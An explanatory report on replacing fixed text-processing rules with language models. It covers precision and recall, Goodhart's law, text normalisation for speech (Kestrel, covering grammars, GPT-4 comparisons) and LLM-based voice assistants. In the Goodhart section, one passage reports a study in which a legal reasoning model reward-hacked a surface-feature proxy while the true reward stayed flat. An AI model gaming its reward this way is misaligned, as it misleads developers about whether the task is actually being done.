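# Replacing fixed text-processing rules with language models: gains, new errors and Goodhart's law

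## Rules, models and the judgement they stand in for

Many programs make small decisions about text. A help desk's program sorts incoming messages, a speech engine selects a way to read "3/4" aloud, and a marking script compares a student's answer with the answer key. Programmers traditionally wrote deterministic rules by hand for these decisions, such as a keyword list or an exact match, which always give the same output for the same input. Increasingly, they use a model call instead. The program sends the text to a trained model, often a large language model (one trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next), and uses the output as the decision.

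Developers usually replace fixed rules with language models because people express the same thing in far more wordings, spellings and formats than any programmer foresees. A trained model handles much of that variety, but it also makes mistakes that the rule never made. Those mistakes matter most when a person or an automatic process starts choosing texts because the model accepts them.

### One rule and its exceptions

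A hypothetical online shop immediately sends a refund form to any customer who reports that an item arrived damaged. A programmer writes a one-line rule that accepts a message if it contains "arrived" with "damaged" or "broken" somewhere after it. The rule accepts both "The lamp arrived damaged" and "My order arrived today and the handle is broken".

Within a week the help desk finds real reports that the rule missed, such as "The vase was in pieces when I opened the box", "Came smashed", "Screen cracked on delivery, not happy" and "It arived damged". The programmer adds "came", "cracked", "smashed", "in pieces" and a few misspellings, but the rule then also accepts messages that don't report damage on arrival. "The wardrobe came in pieces and I can't find the instructions" is about flat-pack furniture, and "It arrived fine, but my son has broken it" describes damage that happened later.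 "Nothing arrived damaged this time, thank you" contains the original pattern word for word, so the programmer adds an exception for "nothing", "no" and "not". That exception wrongly rejects "It arrived not just damaged but soaked", so the programmer adds an exception to the exception. Each patch makes sense for the message that prompted it, but the patches interact, and after fifty of them nobody can confidently predict the effect of adding another.

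Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, recommends giving up the rule at roughly this point. A simple heuristic (a rule of thumb written as code) can be enough to launch a product, he writes, but "a complex heuristic is unmaintainable". His first rule, though, is to launch without machine learning if the data for it isn't there yet, because he estimates that a heuristic gets a team about half the gain it hopes for from a model. He gives no number for "complex". The practitioner's essay *The First Rule of Machine Learning* gives a figure of 195 handcrafted rules, but this seems to be a joke, and the essay's real test is whether anyone can still update the rules without breaking something.

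Zinkevich also expects the learned model to be easier to update and maintain than the heuristic. Other Google engineers were less optimistic. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned that quick wins from machine learning come with technical debt, the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the long-term burden of moving fast. They agree that a model is necessary exactly when nobody can effectively write the desired behaviour as program logic without relying on outside data. But the data then shapes the behaviour, and the ordinary ways of keeping one part of a program separate from another stop working. They call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the shop retrains its model on a thousand new messages about cracked phone screens, its verdicts on lamps may change too. The parts of a long rule also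 interact, but a programmer can trace those interactions line by line.

Some of the drawbacks are easy to overlook. A model typically produces a score, and a person picks the threshold above which the program acts. When the model changes, the old threshold may no longer suit it. Improving one component can also make another perform worse if the other had been adjusted to the first one's faults. A company that rents its model runs this risk every time the provider replaces it. Failures can also go unnoticed. Zinkevich describes a data table behind Google's app store, Play, that was out of date for six months. Nothing crashed, and the team learned how much the fault had reduced installs only when refreshing the table raised the install rate by 2%.

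A shop that uses a large language model seems to avoid much of this because it trains nothing and only writes a prompt, the instructions sent to the model with the message, but prompts also become harder to maintain over time. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts without owners or tests, phrases whose purpose no one remembers, and unstated dependence on one version of a model. Aljohani and Do's *PromptDebt* (2025) examined 93,142 Python files for places where programmers admit to a shortcut, and found that prompts were the main source of such debt specific to language models. The study counts only the debt that programmers noticed and wrote down. Still, it suggests that the accumulated exceptions can survive the replacement, with "ignore flat-pack furniture" written as a sentence in the prompt instead of a pattern in the code.

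### Counting the errors

The shop wants a judgement: this message reports that an item arrived damaged. That judgement is the target. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the target, and both the rule's match and the model's verdict are proxies. Moving from rule to model therefore exchanges one stand-in for another. (A customer who lies outright about a parcel still satisfies this target. Catching liars takes a photograph or a courier's record, and is a separate decision.)

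Either component can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case that it accepts but should reject under the target, such as the wardrobe. A false negative is a case that it rejects but should accept, such as "Came smashed". Precision is the share of accepted cases that it should accept, and recall is the share of cases it should accept that it does accept.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 messages report damage on arrival. The rule accepts 130 of them and 4 of the other 800, so its precision is 97% (130 of 134) and its recall is 65% (130 of 200). It makes 74 errors, 70 of them missed claims. The model accepts 190 of the real claims and 16 other messages, so its precision is 92%, its recall is 95% and it makes 26 errors. Static accuracy is accuracy on a fixed set of examples that nobody produced in order to satisfy the component. It is 97.4% for the model and 92.6% for the rule.

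Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. Even before anyone tries to fool it, the model has cut false negatives from 70 to 10 but raised false positives from 4 to 16. If a refund form sent in error costs the shop five times as much as a missed claim, the rule and the model cost the same, 90 units each. If it costs more than that, the shop should have kept the rule.

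Recall is also hard to measure in practice. Staff see the messages that the component accepts, so they tend to notice false positives, but a missed claim sits in the general queue and looks like any other message. Zinkevich describes a similar problem with spam filters. A team that learns only from the mail it lets through gets a skewed sample, so he recommends letting a random 1% of all traffic past the filter and labelling it. The shop could similarly have someone read a random sample of rejected messages.

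### Goodhart's law

So far the customers have written their messages without thinking about the software. Optimisation pressure is any process, human or automatic, that selects or changes texts according to how the component scores them. Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, describes what such pressure does to a proxy.

In a first-person account reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money in the early 1970s. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart argued at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts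 pressure on it "for control purposes". The easiest version of the paper to find is the reprint in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the number that people try to hit, which in this report is the proxy, not the judgement behind it.

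Neither wording explains how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart can occur even when nobody misbehaves. A score equals the true quantity plus noise, so picking the highest scores also favours those that noise has raised. If the shop can afford fifty instant refunds a day and gives them to the fifty highest-scoring messages, a few will be selected because of an accidentally vivid phrase, and the fifty claims as a group will be weaker than their scores indicate.

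Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for extreme values of a measure reaches cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary messages, those with more damage words are more likely to be real claims, but a message with forty probably comes from someone who pasted in the shop's own returns policy.

In causal Goodhart, the person who relies on the proxy intervenes and breaks its link with the target. Suppose the shop wants to miss fewer claims and puts "Item arrived damaged?" at the top of its contact form. The heading then appears in every message, so the rule accepts them all, while the number of broken parcels stays the same.

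Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. For example, customers who have merely changed their minds about a purchase learn which phrases bring up the refund form and use them. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with the possibly apocryphal story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had started breeding the snakes.

The expected damage depends on how the errors are distributed as well as how many there are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same simple model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which very large values are extremely rare, the law is very weak. If huge errors are more common than that, and the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated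 among the top scores, so that past some point a higher score predicts a worse case. A component that is often slightly wrong can therefore be safer under selection than one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong, because selecting for high scores tends to pick out the very large errors. The same analysis suggests that this strong form can affect essentially any algorithm in a complex environment that the algorithm itself changes, with or without machine learning, so it could affect hand-written rules too.

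In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward computed from surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward fluctuated around zero. This is reward hacking, in which a trained model earns high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task.

### When the senders adapt

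In the example of the invented shop and its 1,000 messages, suppose that 100 of the 800 people with no damage to report learn to write something like "it isn't in a condition I can accept". The model classifies this as a damage report 60% of the time, and the rule never does. Suppose also that the model had already accepted two of these people's original messages, which matches its overall rate of 16 in 800, and that the rule had accepted none. The model now wrongly accepts 60 of the 100 and 14 of the remaining 700.

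| | Real claims missed | Other messages accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, before | 70 | 4 | 74 |
| Model, before | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Rule, after | 70 | 4 | 74 |
| Model, after | 10 | 74 | 84 |

The model used to make about a third as many errors as the rule but now makes more, and its precision has dropped from 92% to 72%. The two make the same number of errors at about 83 senders, roughly one in ten of those without a claim. The model's static accuracy is still 97.4% because the fixed test set contains none of the new messages, so a team that watches only that number will miss the change.

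People can also exploit a rule by learning its keywords, which are often easy to guess, so rules aren't necessarily more robust than models. Suppose the 100 senders discover instead that "arrived damaged" works anywhere in a message, and write "I'm not saying it arrived damaged, I'd just like to return it". If the programmer's patches for "not" don't cover this phrasing, the rule accepts all 100 messages and its errors rise from 74 to 174. If the model wrongly accepts only ten of them, it makes 34 errors in total. The reversal in the table depends on which component's errors are easier to find and trigger.

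Whether a rule or a model is easier to trick can't be settled in general. A trick that works on a deterministic rule works every time and spreads easily from one customer to the next, but a programmer who hears of it can find the responsible line and change it. Nobody can list all the wordings that a model wrongly accepts, so the shop can't block them in advance. Even a trick that works on a model only 60% of the time is useful to someone who can try again. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of three will succeed.

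The effort a sender needs to change the input also matters. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a statistical model fitted to honest data whose inputs people later manipulate at a known cost. They show that standard methods then give biased predictions. For some kinds of cost, they derive a correction that tests each candidate model during fitting on the inputs as people would alter them in response to it. Changing a phrase in an email takes almost no effort, so wording is a poor basis for a decision when someone gains from acceptance. Zinkevich draws a similar conclusion from experience. Users work out which signals raise a post's ranking and adjust their posts to match, so he wants the ranking of good-faith content kept separate from spam filtering, which he calls "a war". He thinks a learned spam filter needs updating at least daily and should give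 a lot of weight to the poster's reputation.

His advice on spam includes plain rules alongside the learned model. Most real replacements are mixed in this way, unlike the shop's. Zinkevich suggests several ways of keeping an old heuristic when a model is introduced. One is to run the heuristic first, so that a message from a blocklisted sender is blocked without running the model. Another is to feed the heuristic's result to the model as one more input. He also suggests a "policy layer", some simple logic that takes the model's output and makes the final decision. Old rules can even supply the labels on which a new model trains, in which case the model may well miss some of the same cases the rules missed. A system that everyone calls rule-based may also pass its text through a trained spelling corrector before the first rule applies. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system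 might consist of at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of it. A design that divides one decision between fixed rules and a model is a hybrid, and most systems that people describe as one or the other are hybrids to some degree.

That makes it hard to say in general whether the model is better than the rule. The question is easier to answer for a particular component, by asking which errors became less common when the model replaced the rule, which new errors appeared, and what pressure, if any, acted on the component.

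## Reading numbers, dates and symbols aloud

Before a text-to-speech program can pronounce "150lb", it has to turn the characters into the words a person would say, "one hundred fifty pounds". Engineers call this step text normalisation. It leaves ordinary words unchanged and converts numbers, dates, times, prices, measurements and abbreviations.

Many of the readings depend on context. "1/4" is a date in "The train leaves on 1/4" and a quantity in "Add 1/4 cup of milk". Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, give the example of "123", which an American reads as "one hundred twenty three" before the word "pages" but as "one twenty three" in a house number on King Avenue. A rating of "4.5/5" is read as "four point five out of five", while "20/20" on an optician's form is "twenty twenty". A programmer can write a rule for each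 of these, but has to write another whenever a new notation comes into use.

The target is the reading a competent speaker would give. Nobody writes "150lb" to fool a speech engine, so there is no optimisation pressure, and accuracy on a fixed test set is about as informative as it ever gets. The component returns words rather than accepting or rejecting its input, and a wrong reading can be anything from slightly ungrammatical to seriously misleading.

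### How Kestrel works

Kestrel, Google's text-normalisation system, consists mostly of hand-written rules. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, Kestrel first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads one at a time. A token can contain spaces, so "Jan.1, 2012" is a single token. The same set of rules assigns each token a class, such as date or money, and stores its parts in labelled fields, here month "January", day "1" and year "2012". Another set of rules then turns these fields into "January the first twenty twelve". The fields help because speech and writing sometimes order things differently. "$30" starts with the currency, so Kestrel swaps the two fields before it produces "thirty dollars".

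Both sets of rules take the form of finite-state transducers. A transducer is a diagram of points joined by arrows, each of which accepts a piece of the input and writes a piece of the output. The program starts at a fixed point, follows arrows that match the text, and produces a reading if it is at an exit point when the text ends. For "3 kg", one arrow might accept "3" and write "three", and another accept "kg" and write "kilograms". In a weighted transducer, each arrow also has a weight, and if several routes fit, the program takes the one with the lowest total weight. A transducer can only write what someone has put on an arrow, so if no arrow turns "kg" into "euros", Kestrel will never make that mistake.

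Kestrel already combines rules with statistical models, although the rules do most of the processing. According to *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization* (Sproat and Jaitly, 2016), it uses trained models to work out the grammatical form of words in languages such as Russian, where number words change their endings. Other statistical models handle transliteration and decide whether to read a capitalised token as a word or letter by letter.

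### Networks trained on Kestrel's output

Writing such grammars takes a lot of skilled labour for every new language, so Sproat and Jaitly, both at Google, tested whether a neural network could learn the task from examples. Examples were hard to find because nobody writes out "six feet" for readers who already understand "6ft". They therefore ran 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia and 290 million words of Russian through Kestrel and used its output as the answer key. They checked about 1,000 examples by hand and estimated that the key was wrong about 0.1% of the time in English and 2.1% in Russian. The networks' scores thus measure agreement with Kestrel, a proxy for the correct reading, so a network would lose marks for correcting one of Kestrel's mistakes.

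They tried recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence piece by piece and keep a running summary of it. One design used two networks: the first generated possible readings of a token from its characters, and the second, a language model, selected the reading that best fit the sentence. The other design used a single network, which took the token with three words on either side and wrote the reading directly. The better version of the two-network design matched Kestrel on 99.3% of English tokens, and the single network matched it on 99.7%.

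Some of the remaining readings were bizarre. The divided design turned "£900 million" into "nine hundred million euros" and "60" into "six". The single network turned "2 mA", two milliamperes, into "two million liters", and 16 gigabytes in a Russian text into 16 hertz. Sproat and Jaitly connect these swaps with a property that is useful in most other tasks. Recurrent networks learn to group words that occur in similar places, and pounds, euros, litres and hertz all occur after numbers. (Learned metrics for translation have a related weakness and can overlook a wrong number in an otherwise good sentence.)

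The overall accuracy hides these errors because most tokens are easy. Of the 92,416 English tokens in the single network's test, 85,755 were ordinary words or punctuation. A program that could not read numbers at all would score nearly 93% by leaving every word alone and treating punctuation as silence. The test contained only 36 sums of money, so misreading one lowers the score for money by almost three percentage points and the overall score by about a thousandth of a point.

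Looking only at the difficult tokens helps, but doesn't separate harmless mistakes from harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues call an error unrecoverable if it conveys wrong information that the listener can't easily correct. If a program reads "the road is 45 km long" as "the road is forty five kilometer long", listeners will still understand. If it reads "45 km" as "thirty five kilometers", the sentence is false but sounds normal, so a listener who can't see the text has no reason to doubt it. The second error is therefore worse, although both count as one wrong token.

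Such errors are also hard to predict. A network that reads three-digit numbers correctly elsewhere may read "April 12, 908" as "April twelfth, nineteen o eight". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because perhaps 99% of the full dates in Wikipedia have a four-digit year. They admit that nobody fully understands why unrecoverable errors occur.

### Covering grammars

Sproat and Jaitly partly fixed this with a covering grammar, a small transducer that lists the acceptable readings of a token without choosing among them. For "24.2kg" it allows only "twenty four point two kilogram" and "twenty four point two kilograms". The network writes its output one word at a time, and at each step the program rules out any word that would lead away from the permitted readings. If the token is "200 kg", then after "two hundred" the network can continue with "kilograms" but not "milligrams".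 When the grammar doesn't match a token, the network runs without restriction.

Such a grammar takes much less effort to build than a full set of rules because it doesn't have to deal with context. The one tested covered only money and measurements. It had about 150 lines of rules, lists of about 450 currency and unit expressions, and a number grammar learned from a few hundred number names. On 1,000 English sentences chosen for their prices and measurements, it raised accuracy from 97.9% to 99.1% for measurements and from 96.5% to 97.1% for money. For example, it corrected the reading of "33 rpm", which had been "thirty two revolutions per minute". Most of the remaining measurement errors involved tokens that the grammar didn't match, such as "1/2 cc" and "600 billion kWh".

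In Russian, the grammar lowered the accuracy score on measurements from 87.7% to 85.6%, mainly because the network no longer copied Kestrel's quirks. Sproat and Jaitly examined the 50 cases that seemed to have got worse. In 34 of them the answer key was wrong, because Kestrel had put silence into a valid measurement. In nearly all the others, Kestrel had corrected a Wikipedia writer's grammar, while the restricted network had read the text as written, which is arguably what a speech program should do.

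Zhang, Sproat and colleagues built faster and more accurate networks and learned most of the covering grammar from data. They also tried a more general repair, training the network to reconstruct the input from its internal states so that its output would stay closer to the text, but this made no significant difference. The covering grammar did help, though the benefit barely shows in overall accuracy, which was 99.84% on the standard English test with or without the grammar.

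A newer English test gave a clearer result. By the time the team collected it, Kestrel had begun to treat phrases such as "5 kilograms" as one token instead of two. The network had been trained on few examples of this format, and its accuracy on measurements was 73.3%, compared with 97.2% on the older test. The covering grammar raised it to 88.5%. The older accuracy figure was a poor guide once the format changed, even though nobody intended the change as a trick.

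Zhang and colleagues also had people correct Kestrel's readings, then tested on 540,000 of the corrected tokens. The covering grammar reduced the network's apparent errors only from 4,410 to 4,330, but all 80 it removed were unrecoverable, such as a sum in euros read as "ninety million dollars". The team then reviewed the remaining 4,330 and decided that 2,794 weren't errors, because either the network's reading was an acceptable variant or the human correction was wrong. That left 1,536 real errors, or 0.28% of tokens. From a sample, they estimated that Kestrel made about 3,600 errors, or 0.67%.

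By 2019, a network with a covering grammar made fewer than half as many mistakes as Kestrel's rules. It still read the Roman numeral "II" as "the third" and, in rare cases, replaced a plain word with an unrelated one, such as "but" with "Sunday", which Kestrel never does. The Kestrel mistakes that the network avoided were milder, such as leaving "ed" unexpanded in "3rd ed". A team would therefore have kept the rules if it cared more about the worst error than about the number of errors.

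### GPT-4 against Kestrel

Sproat returned to the subject in a 2022 essay, *Boring problems are sometimes the most interesting*, arguing that AI couldn't claim success until purely learned methods solved boring problems like this one. He added that "so far nobody has eliminated the problem of unrecoverable errors". *A Chat About Boring Problems* (Zhang, Bartley and colleagues, 2023) quotes the passage and disputes it. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old, but the disagreement continues.

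The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a prompt with 28 example sentences and Kestrel's readings of them. They ran both models on 7,551 test sentences from Google's Wikipedia data, sampling 20 outputs for each sentence and keeping the most common one. After some automatic cleaning, GPT-4's readings differed from Kestrel's in 540 cases. The researchers checked these by hand and found 108 errors by GPT-4 and 174 by Kestrel, so GPT-4 made 38% fewer. GPT-3.5 made 264. But nine of GPT-4's errors were unrecoverable, compared with one of Kestrel's.

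Zhang, Bartley and colleagues think that fear of such errors is overstated. Nine in 7,551 sentences is about 0.1%, and on their first pass they considered only three of the nine egregious. A listener could still guess the original from some of the others. For instance, GPT-4 read "in 1893 - 94" as "in eighteen ninety three ninety fourths", which is wrong but keeps the digits. They point out that Kestrel's single unrecoverable error was to read "student stories of 9/11" as "nine elevenths", and that GPT-4 got this right. They think earlier work made neural systems look worse than they were by counting acceptable variants as errors, and that a few added constraints might remove the remaining unrecoverable errors.

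Sproat's argument, which the two earlier papers he co-wrote set out in more detail, depends less on the error rate than on nobody knowing which sentence will go wrong. GPT-4 read the catalogue number "cd 004913" as "c d four zero four nine one three", although nothing about the number looks difficult, and a listener who wrote it down would have the wrong one. With Kestrel, an engineer who hears of an error such as "nine elevenths" can find the rule responsible and fix it for every later sentence.

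GPT-4 also rewrites the whole sentence, which Zhang, Sproat and colleagues had already warned against. They tested a translation-style network that worked on complete sentences, and it turned "they've" into "they avenue". They argued that errors in such a design are harder to correct because it is difficult to tell which token produced which output words. In one sentence, GPT-4 replaced "mooted" with "suggested", an error that a grammar for numbers and dates can't make.

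Which system is better depends on how serious an unrecoverable error is, as it did with the shop's refund forms. GPT-4 made 99 ordinary errors and Kestrel made 173, so the two systems are equally good if one unrecoverable error is about as bad as nine ordinary ones. It may well be less serious than that for someone listening to an encyclopedia article, but it is surely more serious when the sentence gives a bank balance or a dose of medicine. A service that read a million sentences a day would make about 1,200 unrecoverable errors a day at GPT-4's rate and about 130 at Kestrel's.

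The difference between one and nine unrecoverable errors is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the counts are so small. If the two systems were equally prone to these errors, a split of ten at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

The researchers also looked for Kestrel's errors only where its reading differed from GPT-4's, so a mistake that both systems made counted against neither. Such mistakes seem likely, since GPT-4 was working from examples that Kestrel had labelled. Counting them would leave the gap between the systems at 66 errors but reduce GPT-4's percentage advantage. With 100 shared mistakes, for example, the totals would be 208 for GPT-4 and 274 for Kestrel, and GPT-4's advantage would shrink from 38% to 24%.

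Finally, the grading needed rules too. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 sometimes added remarks such as "No need for normalization", and the researchers removed the common ones before comparing outputs. They used a finite-state grammar to treat "August fourth" and "fourth of August" as the same reading, a dictionary to reconcile British and American spelling, and further checks for punctuation and articles. Most of this is fair, because there are several correct ways to say a date. But a speech product built on these models would also have to filter out the remarks, or it would read them aloud to users, so the comparison in practice tested each model together with some cleaning rules.

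### Choosing among a grammar's candidates

The constraints that Zhang, Bartley and colleagues had in mind resemble a design that three of them, Bakhturina, Zhang and Ginsburg, had published a year earlier in *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization* (2022). In that design, a grammar lists the possible readings and a language model only picks one.

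For "The train leaves on 1/4", the grammar produces "January fourth", "one quarter", "one divided by four" and the half-converted "one/four". The weights on the arrows penalize leaving anything unconverted, so the program can discard "one/four" by dropping every candidate whose total weight is clearly higher than the lowest. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, to score how well the sentence's words can be predicted from one another. The program picks the candidate with the best score. BERT needs no examples of written text paired with its spoken form, which Sproat and Jaitly had found hard to get.

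With a covering grammar, the network writes the reading and the grammar blocks certain words, but only for tokens the grammar matches. Here the language model only chooses from a list of candidate readings. It can't add a digit or swap pounds for euros, because no candidate on the list does so.

Bakhturina and colleagues compared their hybrid with the grammar alone and with Duplex, a neural system trained on 800,000 sentences of Google's data. The figures are the share of sentences each system read correctly.

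| Test sentences | Grammar alone | Duplex network | Grammar and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 ambiguous sentences | 68.8% | 55.4% | 94.4% |
| 7,551 from Google's Wikipedia data | 97.3% | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| 7,677 from audiobooks | 98.7% | 90.4% | 99.0% |

Duplex did best on the kind of data it had trained on and fell far behind on other data. It read "10001" as "one hundred thousand one", for instance. The hybrid's large gain on ambiguous sentences comes from a set that the researchers designed to be confusing, so it shows how much the language model helps when context matters, but not how often that happens. On the two ordinary sets, the gain over the grammar alone was half a percentage point or less, which may be worth having but is a small improvement for a developer who already has a good grammar.

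Both halves of the hybrid still cause errors. The grammar had no rule for "75F", so the system read a thermostat setting as "seventy five F". The language model sometimes chose "Henry three" over "Henry the third", perhaps because its training text used the written form, "Henry III". These errors are mild, but dangerous ones are still possible, because the design rules out invented readings without guaranteeing that the model chooses correctly among the permitted ones. If a grammar offers both "January fourth" and "April first" for "1/4", and the model picks the wrong one, a passenger could turn up on the wrong day.

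### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*PolyNorm* (Wong, Alshehri and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini with the rule-based system that Apple uses in Siri. The test covered eight languages with 540 examples each, 20 for each of 27 classes, including ISBNs, chemical formulas and musical notation. A language model drafted the examples and human experts corrected them. The prompts drew on a separate set of 80 to 100 worked examples for each language.

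GPT-4o did better than Siri's rules in all eight languages. Its word error rate (roughly, the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the length of the correct reading) was 4.28% in American English, against 9.84% for the rules, and 4.56% in Italian, against 15.02%. The smaller model beat the rules in seven languages and was slightly worse in Lithuanian. These error rates look high next to the 99% accuracies on Wikipedia because the test includes rare notations as often as common ones.

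The comparison probably favors the models slightly. Apple's team repeatedly revised the prompt examples after studying the models' mistakes on development data, while Siri's rules predate the test and nobody tuned them to it. Some of the rules' listed errors also look trivial, such as a German house number written as "fünf und vierzig" instead of "fünfundvierzig", which differs only in its spaces. Word error rate also treats all wrong words alike, so "thirty five" for "forty five" counts as one wrong word, and so does "kilometer" for "kilometers". The results are good evidence that a prompted model now covers more notations than a mature set of rules, with much less work per language, but they don't show whether unrecoverable errors have become rarer.

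Developers still write new grammars partly because of those errors. In *Tha*, Yath (2026) presents hand-written finite-state grammars for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, and says people usually prefer grammars for this job because models occasionally misread a number. Khmer makes the work harder because it puts no spaces between words, and short number words also occur inside ordinary ones. For example, the word for "two" begins a word that means "melodious".

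Yath reports two main weaknesses in Tha, both of which would have been familiar to Kestrel's developers. The first is that some tokens are ambiguous without context. A dash between two numbers may mark a range or a football score, and Tha decides by looking for sports words or team names nearby. The second is variant spelling. In Yath's test, the part of Tha that converts spoken words back to digits failed on a common phonetic spelling of "seven". It read the beginning of the word as "five", which turned 17 into 15 with some letters left over. Adding that spelling fixed every such case in the test, but Yath says his own examples wouldn't have revealed the problem because they all used the standard spelling.

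Tha's rules can also produce unrecoverable errors. Khmer writers often use a dot to separate thousands, so Tha reads "503.811" as 503,811, even when the writer meant a decimal a thousand times smaller. Unlike a network's errors, this one happens every time a number has that format, Yath documents it, and users who work mainly with decimals can switch the rule off. For ambiguities that need more context, he suggests the 2022 approach, in which a language model chooses among the readings and the grammar keeps the conversion exact. He hasn't yet compared Tha with a language model that handles the whole task.

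## Voice commands in the home

If a voice assistant misinterprets a command, the wrong lamp comes on or the morning alarm doesn't ring. For about a decade, Amazon's Alexa, launched in 2014 with the Echo speaker, and Google Assistant sorted spoken requests into a fixed list of actions. Both companies are now replacing that design with one built around a large language model. Amazon began rolling out Alexa+ in March 2025, and Google followed with Gemini for Home later that year.

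The target here is the action the speaker wanted. Wording varies more than it did for dates and prices, because a person who wants more light can name a lamp, name a room or just complain that it's dark.

### Intents and slots

The older assistants handled a command in four steps. A speech recogniser turned the sound into text. A classifier then assigned the text to an intent, one of a fixed set of things the assistant could do, such as setting a timer or switching on a device. Next, the program filled the intent's slots, which are the details the action needs, such as a duration for a timer or a name or room for a light. Finally, the assistant ran the code that programmers had written for that intent.

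Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, calls these assistants "template matchers" in *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), an article by Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge, reposted by Digitpatrox. He says they look for a keyword and then expect one to three more words, such as a station name after "play radio". This description fits how the assistants felt to use, but they relied less on hand-written rules than it suggests. The speech recogniser was a trained model, and the intent classifier generally was too. The classifier learned from example phrasings and could accept wordings that nobody had listed.

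The set of actions, however, was fixed, so a misheard request could start the wrong song but could not produce an action that no programmer had written. Similarly, the language model in the text-normalisation hybrid chose among candidate readings from a grammar.

Google's launch announcement, *Gemini for Home*, gives an example of a command the older design struggled with. Someone upstairs says, "I'm about to cook, can you turn on the lights by the stove". The recogniser probably transcribes this correctly. The classifier has to choose a single intent, and "turn on" suggests switching on a device, though "cook" might make it choose recipes. The program then puts "lights by the stove" into the device slot and searches for a device with that name. If the owner named the lamps "kitchen lights" when installing them, the search fails and the assistant replies that it doesn't know the device. If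 the program picks up only the word "lights", it may switch on the lights in the speaker's room upstairs.

The owner can fix this by adding "lights by the stove" as another name, or by setting up a routine, a stored series of actions that starts when someone says a chosen phrase. Both fixes are small hand-written rules, and they accumulate much like the damage words at the online shop. Most people instead learned which wording worked and kept using it.

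### Composing the command

In the newer design, the language model receives the request with information about the home, such as its rooms and devices, and a description of the functions it can call. There is still no device called "lights by the stove", but the model has learned from ordinary text that stoves are in kitchens. It can therefore write a function call, a line of code that instructs the lighting software to switch on the kitchen lights. The software then turns those lights on, even though the speaker is upstairs.

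Google also claims that Gemini can handle exceptions, as in "turn off all the lights, except for the office lights", and several instructions in one sentence. Users can create an automation by describing it, for example one that turns on the porch lights and locks the front door at sunset. If a user asks for a timer for an egg without saying how long, Gemini is supposed to work out the minutes.

Each of these abilities adds a step that can go wrong. Riedl notes that the model has to write the call in exactly the right syntax, whereas the old program only had to detect a keyword. The model could also pick the wrong room, use a device name that doesn't exist, or give a friendly reply without making any call. The same request can lead to different calls on different days, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

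According to Digital Trends' *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, a new Amazon toolkit lets manufacturers connect all the features of their appliances to Alexa+. A user can describe a dirty football shirt that tolerates only cold water, and the model picks one of a washing machine's 30 cycles. This is a real gain, because the user doesn't have to memorise 30 spoken commands. But with so many cycles to choose from, the model may pick the wrong one, and a user who doesn't know the cycles may not notice.

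### What testers found

Several independent testers confirmed that the new assistants accept much freer language. Daniel Wroclawski tried the new Alexa in his own house for Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025). It obeyed "Turn on the light over the sink" although the device had another name, and it turned on the extractor fan when he remarked that the bathroom was damp. The old Alexa had often failed with his five-year-old son, who pauses and repeats words, but the new one understood him nearly every time. Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review* reports that the assistant also coped well in a household in India, where speakers aged nine to seventy used English, Hindi and a mixture of the two.

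The complaints are mostly about things that used to work. After the upgrade, Alexa+ couldn't reliably run the voice-activated routine for Tuohy's Bosch coffee machine, and it gave a different explanation almost every time. She writes that the old assistants generally turned on the lights if the user got the wording right, while their successors are inconsistent with lights, timers, music and routines. Yet Alexa+ correctly handled "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", a request that involves two devices without naming them.

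Wroclawski had a milder version of the same problem. For weeks Alexa+ failed to recognise a motorised kitchen curtain he had added to the app, and then one day it began to work. Apple's Siri, still an older kind of assistant, had operated the curtain without difficulty the whole time.

Google's Gemini for Home drew similar complaints. Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)*, based on a couple of months of use, describes it as considerably slower than its predecessor and sometimes less accurate. In the German column *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (mobiFlip, 2026), the writer describes turning Alexa+ off after a week because it had spoiled the simple functions he kept the device for. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who had read about a dozen reviews of Alexa+ by the autumn of 2025, remarked that they called it an upgrade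 while mostly describing a downgrade.

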